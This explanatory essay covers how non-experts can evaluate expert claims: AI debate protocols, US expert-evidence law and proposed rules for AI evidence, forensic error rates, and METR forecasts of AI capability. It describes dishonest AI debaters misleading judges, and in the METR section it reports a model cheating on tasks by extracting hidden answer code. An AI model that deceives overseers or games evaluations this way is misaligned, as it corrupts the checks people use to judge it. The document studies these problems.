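Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates between people on physics questions and found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, most of which they could counter. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy is to save a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and show the judge any contradiction. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which meaning would help.

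Another problem was that a debater could win by exaggerating a probability. Suppose an event has a 98% chance, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge gives the win to whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the event happens and 5.3 points less when it doesn't, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

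They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can show that it is the product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. A debater who claims that it has no factors can split that claim into two, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The opponent knows that at least one half is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably do so could find the factors by repeating the process. In the example of the 1,024 river records, the debate worked because the consultant always knew which half to challenge.

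Suppose the engineer uses a 200-step calculation to argue that clearing the forest had no effect. One wrong step makes the conclusion false. The consultant knows it is false from her experience of other valleys, but each step looks sound to both her and the engineer. If the council asks her about step 57, she can honestly say only that it has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, so the council reasonably accepts it. The council will accept the other 199 steps for the same reason, and will therefore accept the false conclusion.

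Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the council examines ten at random, it has a 95% chance of missing the mistake. A correct calculation would also pass, so ten clean checks raise a 50% belief in the conclusion to only 51%. The council would have to check 190 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake.

The council also can't reject every long argument. The engineer's calculation might be correct, and even if it is, a dishonest consultant could say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence may rest on concepts and instincts built up over many cases, so the argument they construct for a judge can be quite different from their actual reasons. If it is, their expertise may not help them find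 a mistake in it.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build a misleading argument without knowing where the mistake is. The debater argues from many related claims, each of which would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but each claim sounds like something an honest expert would say.

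### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to avoid this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find a false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can decide. If the prover can't show that any of the probabilities are wrong, the estimator wins.

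In a simplified version of the river example, the consultant gives each of the 200 steps a 99.5% chance of being right. That implies one mistake on average, so the conclusion could still be false. The engineer doesn't know where the mistake is either and can't show that any of her figures should be higher or lower, so he loses even though the consultant never found his mistake.

But a correct 200-step calculation could lose in the same way, because its result depends on whether each step is 99.5% or 100% likely to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the main one. Suppose the engineer has evidence from five other valleys, and each piece has an independent 90% chance of being sound. His conclusion has a 59% chance of holding if it needs all five pieces,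 but a 99% chance if any three are enough. In the second case, the consultant can't defeat it by disputing a few percentage points.

The paper proves that an honest prover who can find a stable argument, and can answer the smaller questions in it, wins against any dishonest estimator. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing effort, whether or not the argument is stable. When a true claim has no stable argument, the procedure rejects it. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

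The proofs assume that the judge is right about the small claims at the end, and they don't show how many real questions have stable arguments. Independent evidence can make an argument stable, but deciding whether evidence is independent can take domain knowledge, as when one storm floods several valleys. A council can still use the idea by asking the engineer which steps could be wrong without changing his conclusion, and by giving less weight to an argument in which every step has to be right.

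### When experts disagree about background assumptions

A debater wants to win, which is different from wanting to find out why the two sides disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, often with a neutral colleague, and state their predictions in advance.

In an early example, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about how to set goals at work. Latham had found that people performed about as well when a manager assigned their goals as when they helped to choose them, while Erez had found that assigned goals worked worse. They designed joint experiments with a third psychologist, Edwin Locke, and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters had given their instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained the reasons for an assigned goal and encouraged people to reach it, while Erez's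 had only told people what the goal was.

Both sets of results were sound, and a judge who had to pick a winner would have missed the explanation. Each side thought its own way of assigning a goal was normal, so a debate over whose data were better might never have mentioned the difference. The council's experts could have a similar disagreement if the engineer uses "cleared" to mean felled and replanted, and the consultant uses it to mean felled and paved over. Asking them to plan a measurement together would make them say which they mean.

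Collaboration works less well when the assumption is about how the world generally behaves. The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI and existential catastrophe was also an adversarial collaboration, and its concerned and sceptical groups still ended far apart. They disagreed less about the next few years than they did about the longer run and about how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs, which no experiment could settle by 2030. If the engineer and the consultant disagree in this way, the council can at least ask each of them what the yearly chance of a flood would be under the other's assumption. If each gives the other's original figure, the assumption accounts for their whole disagreement.

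Neither method is likely to uncover an assumption that both experts share, such as that future storms will be like past ones. The consultant could criticize the engineer's forecast for relying on it, but that would weaken her own forecast too. A council that wants someone to question the assumption needs a third expert whose forecast doesn't depend on it, such as a climate scientist.

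## How do courts and regulators judge expert claims?

Courts have had to rule on experts' claims for centuries. In 1782 an English court considered whether an embankment had caused a harbour in Norfolk to silt up, and Lord Mansfield allowed the engineer John Smeaton to give his opinion. The court needed that opinion because it didn't know how harbours silt up, which also made it hard to tell whether Smeaton was right.

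In American federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert, and the jury decides how much to believe the testimony. Laypeople rarely ask whether a field's methods work, so the judge's screening matters a good deal.

### From general acceptance to Daubert

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts followed a 1923 decision called *Frye*, which admitted a scientific technique only if the relevant field generally accepted it. A judge could apply this test without understanding the science. But the test relied on each field's judgment of its own techniques, so it offered no protection against a mistake that the whole field shared.

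The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The Court told judges to decide whether an expert's method was reliable, and suggested five things to consider:

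- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the field generally accepts it

The Court didn't intend these factors as a checklist, and it told judges to look at methods, not conclusions. It weakened that distinction four years later in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with huge doses. Applying that study to him meant assuming that adults respond like infants, people like mice, and small doses like large ones. The mice also had a different cancer from his. The Court said a judge may find "simply too great an analytical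 gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

An analytical gap is a domain assumption that the expert has left out or stated without support. The river town's consultant would leave such a gap if she had studied only steep mountain valleys and applied the results to a river on a plain. Justice Stevens objected in *Joiner* that scientists may reasonably draw a conclusion from many studies together even when no single study would justify it. A judge who rejects the studies one by one will miss the support they provide together.

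*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. A passenger had died after a tyre burst. An engineer who examined tyres by sight and touch looked for four signs of underinflation or overloading, and blamed a defect if he found fewer than two. The tyre was old and bald in places, with badly repaired punctures. The Court accepted that someone might learn a lot from inspecting tyres, but saw no evidence that this rule could identify the cause in this case. It said an expert should be as rigorous in court as other experts in the field are in their ordinary work.

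Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment added that the judge must find each of these more likely than not to be true. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, many judges had been leaving such questions to the jury. An expert can still testify that a flood has a 2% chance of happening, because the more-likely-than-not standard applies to the expert's method, not to the flood.

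Courts therefore use several of the methods that an evaluator of forecasts has:

| What the court asks | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method, and how often is it wrong? | Tested performance |
| Are there standards for applying it? | Tested performance, since an error rate means little if everyone applies the method differently |
| Are the facts or data sufficient? | Premise audit |
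| Does the opinion follow from the data? | Premise audit |
| Did the expert apply the method reliably to this case? | Premise audit |
| Have other experts reviewed and accepted it? | Agreement among experts |

### What error-rate studies changed

For decades judges admitted evidence from forensic pattern matching, in which an examiner compares two fingerprints, bullets or bite marks and says whether they have the same source. The examiners had training, long experience and the acceptance of their field, and some fingerprint examiners testified that their method had an error rate of zero. But they had not been tested on samples whose true source the tester knew.

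In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one person or source with high certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further and said that such a method could be shown to work only through "black-box" studies, which score examiners' answers without asking how they reached them. These studies suit pattern matching because examiners often can't state the rule they used to decide that two prints were similar enough, so there is very little reasoning to audit.

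Fingerprint examiners did fairly well. Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners, who declared six false matches in about 4,000 comparisons of prints from different people and missed 7.5% of the true matches. PCAST accepted the method but warned that the false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on this study, or 1 in 18 based on a smaller one. Bite-mark examiners did much worse, and PCAST found that they couldn't even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

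An error rate can depend on how inconclusive answers are counted, which is easy to overlook. In a 2014 Ames Laboratory study, 218 firearms examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly declared 22 matches, correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

| How one treats "inconclusive" | Error rate |
|---|---|
| As a correct answer | 22 of 2,178, or 1.0% |
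| As no answer | 22 of 1,443, or 1.5% |
| As an error | 757 of 2,178, or 35% |

The last figure is unfair to examiners, since one who can't tell should say so. But the first is too favorable to them if they answer "inconclusive" more often when they know they are being tested. The US Department of Justice rejected PCAST's conclusions and said PCAST had ignored other relevant studies.

Courts have mostly continued to admit these methods, though some now limit what examiners may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered the error-rate studies at length. It ruled that an examiner could say marks on a bullet were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the bullet had definitely come from it.

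### Can judges apply the factors?

Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote in *Daubert* that he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and that he suspected some other judges wouldn't either.

Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. So judges understood the factors that let them defer to other experts better than those that concern testing. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to their decisions.

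These judges worked alone from a written summary. In a real case, the other side could hire an expert to point out the missing control group, but only if it could afford one. Risinger (2000) found that civil defendants who challenged expert evidence under *Daubert* usually won, while criminal defendants usually lost. The cases differed in other ways too, but it is hard to believe that prosecutors' experts were so much more reliable than civil plaintiffs' experts, given what the forensic studies later found.

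Judges can also appoint their own experts. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed four neutral scientists, who reported in 1998 that the research didn't show that implants caused the diseases in question. Judges seldom do this, partly because it is slow and someone has to pay the experts. The judge also still has to evaluate expertise when choosing the scientists.

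### When the expert is a program

An expert who relies on an AI system has to satisfy Rule 702, but a party might offer the system's output without any expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

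In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended a new Rule 707 for public comment. The rule would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that the proposal exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, and was meant to cover evidence such as an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

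By the committee's count, 3 of the 59 written comments supported the proposed rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. According to the National Law Review, a trial lawyers' group feared the rule would affect routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence because it seemed to invite them to do without an expert. In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that Rule 702's vocabulary was written for human experts and that machines need standards of their own. The committee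 replied that an expert who relied on an AI system would then have to satisfy two different sets of standards.

The sides also disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. The Justice Department told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert had yet to appear in court, and that judges could already deal with it. A federal public defender said her colleagues were seeing it now. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that analyzes the copy and infers the owner's key contacts.

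In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exemption for instruments and requires advance notice to the other side. It "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee didn't publish this draft for comment and decided to consult technical experts and litigators first.

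The panelists met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft rule makes this difficult because its definition, borrowed from a 2020 statute, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this covers a spreadsheet that extends a flood record by ten years. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee's chair had earlier pointed out that even a rule published in summer 2026 couldn't take effect before December 2028, so judges will have to use the existing rules for the next few years.

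### Can a validation test replace an expert?

The committee considered three versions of the redraft, which differ on when an expert is required. One always required an expert to persuade the judge that the system was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the other side could cross-examine someone. The committee preferred the version with an exception. According to its draft note, "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate might be enough without an expert.

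People who favour tests can point to the forensic studies. Examiners' explanations of their method had reassured courts for decades, and only scoring their answers revealed how often the method failed. Many AI systems produce results that nobody can explain. The draft note says that judges should usually reject such output, but that a party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show from validation studies that it is seldom wrong, so courts would still usually hear about the tests from an expert.

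The case for keeping the expert is that someone has to explain what a test result means. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. A match may be reliable if the police had one suspect for other reasons and compared his face with the footage. But if they found him by searching a database of 100,000 people, the program would produce about 100 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program always recognises him, a match alone gives only about a 1% chance that this is the right man. A technician who just ran the program wouldn't know to mention this, and a validation report might not mention it either.

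According to the draft note, a judge should also ask whether the test conditions were similar to those of the case, whether the training data represented the people involved, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side could get access to it. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that access will be a problem, because many of the best tools are proprietary and their makers are reluctant to disclose how they work.

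An expert therefore seems hard to avoid, but their main job may be to explain the test rather than the program. The law professor Andrea Roth, whose suggestions shaped the redraft, told the committee that she read it as allowing the expert to do this in a written statement. That would cost less than live testimony, but no one could cross-examine the statement.

### A model that failed where hospitals used it

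Epic Systems' sepsis model shows why the conditions of a test matter. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, also offered a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, though few independent researchers had tested it.

Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. At the threshold the hospital used, the results were:

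| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only 12% of its warnings were right. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital first. But a hospital can't know how much tuning a model needs until someone has tested it there. Epic later advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

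Kamran and colleagues (2024) found a further problem that resembles temporal leakage. The model looked accurate when they counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, but it did about as well as chance when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. It may have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would not help them. Both studies concern an old version of the model, and newer ones may do better.

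### Matching the evidence to the decision

Under Rule 702, courts apply the same "more likely than not" standard to expert testimony whether the case concerns a dented car or a murder. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead proposed, in January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs, that the evidence a company must provide should depend on what it uses the model for.

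The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. It plans its tests only after these steps, then carries them out, records the results and judges whether they are good enough for that use.

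In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so trial patients have to stay in hospital for monitoring after each dose. A company wants to use a model to pick out low-risk patients who can go home. If the model alone decides, both its influence and the possible harm are high, so the company needs strong evidence for it. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could also hurt someone, but the manufacturer measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence for it.

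If the evidence falls short, the company can keep the model and test it more thoroughly, add safeguards, or give it less influence by combining it with other evidence. Under the guidance, companies should also keep checking a model in use, because its performance can change when its input data change.

The river town's council could treat an AI system's flood forecast the same way. If it only wants to know where to put three new gauges, a mistake would do little harm and a modest backtest might be enough. If the forecast alone would decide whether to build the levee, the council should want results from similar rivers, on floods that couldn't have been in the system's data. If nobody can supply those results, the council can give the forecast less influence by treating it as one piece of evidence alongside the engineer's calculation.

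## How well do these checks work on forecasts of AI progress?

Like the town council, most people who read forecasts about AI don't know enough about machine learning to judge between experts who disagree. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, would happen in 2027 after all (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). That same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like this greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in real research. Much of the dispute is about one chart, and an outsider can check a good deal of it even without that knowledge.

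### What the time horizon measures

The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main quantity, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do a set of software tasks while METR times them. If nobody has produced a usable time for a task, researchers estimate one.
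2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits the curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) to the results. Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Nor does the model have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

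Two domain assumptions are easy to miss. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the code. Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have a clear test of success. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

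People still extrapolate from the METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, describing the chart as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems.

### From five hours to a working month

Suppose an evaluator wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is about 31 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. METR also gave three doubling times, each from a different stretch of the data. The evaluator can get a date by multiplying one of them by 4.97 and counting forward from November 2025.

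| Change to the calculation | Date of a working month |
|---|---|
| Models since 2024 (doubling every 88.6 days) | February 2027 |
| Models since 2023 (130.8 days) | September 2027 |
| Models since 2019 (196.5 days) | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, starting from the top of Opus 4.5's 95% interval (729 minutes) | April 2027 |
| Since 2023, starting from the bottom of the interval (170 minutes) | January 2028 |
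| Since 2023, requiring 80% success instead of 50% | November 2028 |

This small sensitivity analysis needs no knowledge of AI. The choice of starting year moves the predicted date by 17 months, while the full uncertainty in METR's measurement of Opus 4.5 moves it by nine. An evaluator should therefore spend more time asking why a forecaster used the data since 2024 than how well METR measured one model. The last row assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons and are about a tenth as long, which was the ratio for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

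All these dates are calculated from January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% lower starting value would by itself delay the date when horizons reach a working month by only one to two months.

The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. When it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

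### METR audits its own number

After finding the mistake, METR looked for others. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) focused on Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model it had tested, with a horizon of 12 hours. METR varied assumptions that few outsiders would have thought of.

A model can succeed at more of METR's tasks and get a shorter time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks. METR's curve of success rate against task length can fit these failures only by falling more gently, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced the failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

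About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of task.

The estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of people's individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and researchers' guesses within a factor of four. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and guessed the rest. A task that looks very long in noisy data is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, so the noise probably raises the strongest models' horizons. Correcting for it might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that it is very unsure.

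METR concludes that other reasonable statistical choices mostly lower its time-horizon estimates for recent models but keep them within its confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. It thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these statistical choices.

METR found that the corrections mostly affect the newest models, so the errors make the trend look steeper than it is. If every model's horizon were too high by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged, and halving the horizons would delay the forecast by only one doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours a year later, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, and at that rate it would reach a working month in February 2027. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise, METR estimates a horizon of 5 hours 20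 minutes for Opus 4.6. The doubling time is then about 143 days, and the horizon would reach a working month in January 2028.

### When the model cheats

Results can depend heavily on one scoring decision, as they did for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

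| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest values are about 4.6 doublings apart, nearly as far as Opus 4.5 was from a working month. Under the last rule, AI had already passed a working month by June 2026. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, an evaluator can't count Sol as further evidence for it.

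An outsider can understand this dispute better than most disputes between specialists, because it is about what one wants to know. Someone who wants to use an AI system for work should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what a system could do if it ignored its instructions might not.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a separate forecast of when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. One version of that forecast extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the model.

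titotal's main complaint was about this curve, and anyone can check the mathematics. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whatever it is today.

| Horizon today | Months to a working month, doublings speeding up | Months to a working month, constant doublings |
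|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 | 38 |
| 15 seconds | 32 | 61 |

If today's systems were 60 times worse, the date forecast by the accelerating curve would be only seven months later. An evaluator should be wary when a forecast about AI progress barely depends on how good AI is now, because most of the answer comes from the choice of curve.

titotal also ran the curve backwards and argued that it fitted METR's past data badly. METR had reached a similar conclusion about a related curve. Its researchers compared several shapes on models released up to March 2025, and found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. In addition, titotal found that a graph the authors had used to publicise their forecast didn't show the curve in their model.

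Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, accepted several of the criticisms but defended the idea of acceleration. A system that could do any task a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, so if such a system is possible, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. The authors also suggested that getting from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than getting from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

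The reply shifts the question from arithmetic to how AI systems learn, which an outsider can't judge. The argument that the curve must eventually bend doesn't show that it will bend this decade. METR's doubling times are shorter for more recent data (196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 since 2023 and 88.6 since 2024), which could mean that progress is accelerating or that recent horizons are overestimated.

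| Point in dispute | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The accelerating curve reaches infinity in a fixed time | Yes, with school mathematics |
| The forecast barely depends on today's horizon | Yes, by changing one number |
| The curve fits past data badly | Yes, since METR publishes its data |
| The publicity graph doesn't match the model | Yes, with help from someone who reads code |
| Doublings get easier as tasks get longer | No |

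The critique showed that the model gave little support to the forecast, not that the forecast was wrong. The forecasters had always said that their dates also rested on judgement. In December 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, yet within a year Kokotajlo had returned to 2027. Changing one's mind on new evidence is a good sign in a forecaster, but an evaluator who sees the date move by years in each direction should conclude that the evidence doesn't determine it very closely.

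### How the near-term predictions turned out

*AI 2027* made predictions about 2025 that were specific enough to score. Its authors graded them in early 2026 and concluded that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their descriptive predictions were on track. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028.

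Forecasters who grade themselves can choose how to measure success, so it helps that other people had also been checking the scenario's predictions. In August 2025, readers of the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to about 75%, which was about half the predicted increase.

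Another reader thought GPT-5 had largely refuted the accelerating curve. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve on a graph from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. The reader didn't see how any model could improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year, and none did. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, on the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces. The curve was off by only a few months, so anyone who dismissed it in August 2025 would soon have had to reconsider.

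The simple extrapolations from January 2026 can also face an outcome that nobody had when METR published them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from coverage in The Information. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the three doubling times imply these horizons for that month:

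| Doubling time from models | Horizon implied for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 49 hours |
| Since 2023 | 24 hours |
| Since 2019 | 14 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the fastest of the three did best. The comparison is rough, because METR's previous change of tasks alone moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Faisal also gives a new doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month by about April 2027.

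Forecasters who expected slower progress have also been wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026, it said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

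The best-known forecast of fast AI progress overestimated progress in 2025, while the median expert has underestimated it so far. One side's error doesn't show that the other will be right about later years.

### Do benchmark results say anything about the long run?

These results help an evaluator choose between long-run forecasts only if the forecasters would have predicted the results differently. Suppose one forecaster expects AI systems to automate research by 2030 and another expects it after 2045. If the first had given a 60% chance that the horizon would reach a working week in 2026 and the second had given 20%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an evaluator who started at 50% should put 75% on the earlier date. But the second forecaster may have expected benchmarks to rise quickly and doubted only that the gains would carry over to real work. Both might then have said 60%, and the result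 would not be evidence for either date. As with the existential risk tournament, accuracy over a few years may not favour either view of the long run.

The important assumption is therefore the one that connects METR's tasks to real research, which METR has started to test. Its update included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as reported in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

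Naam bases his case on data from inside the companies. He calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher. He says the gap is growing, because the length of task on which OpenAI's systems reach 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

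This should be treated the same way as the accelerating curve, and the 80% is an obvious choice to vary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. One can fit METR's curve to each pair of rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, and read off both horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
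| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
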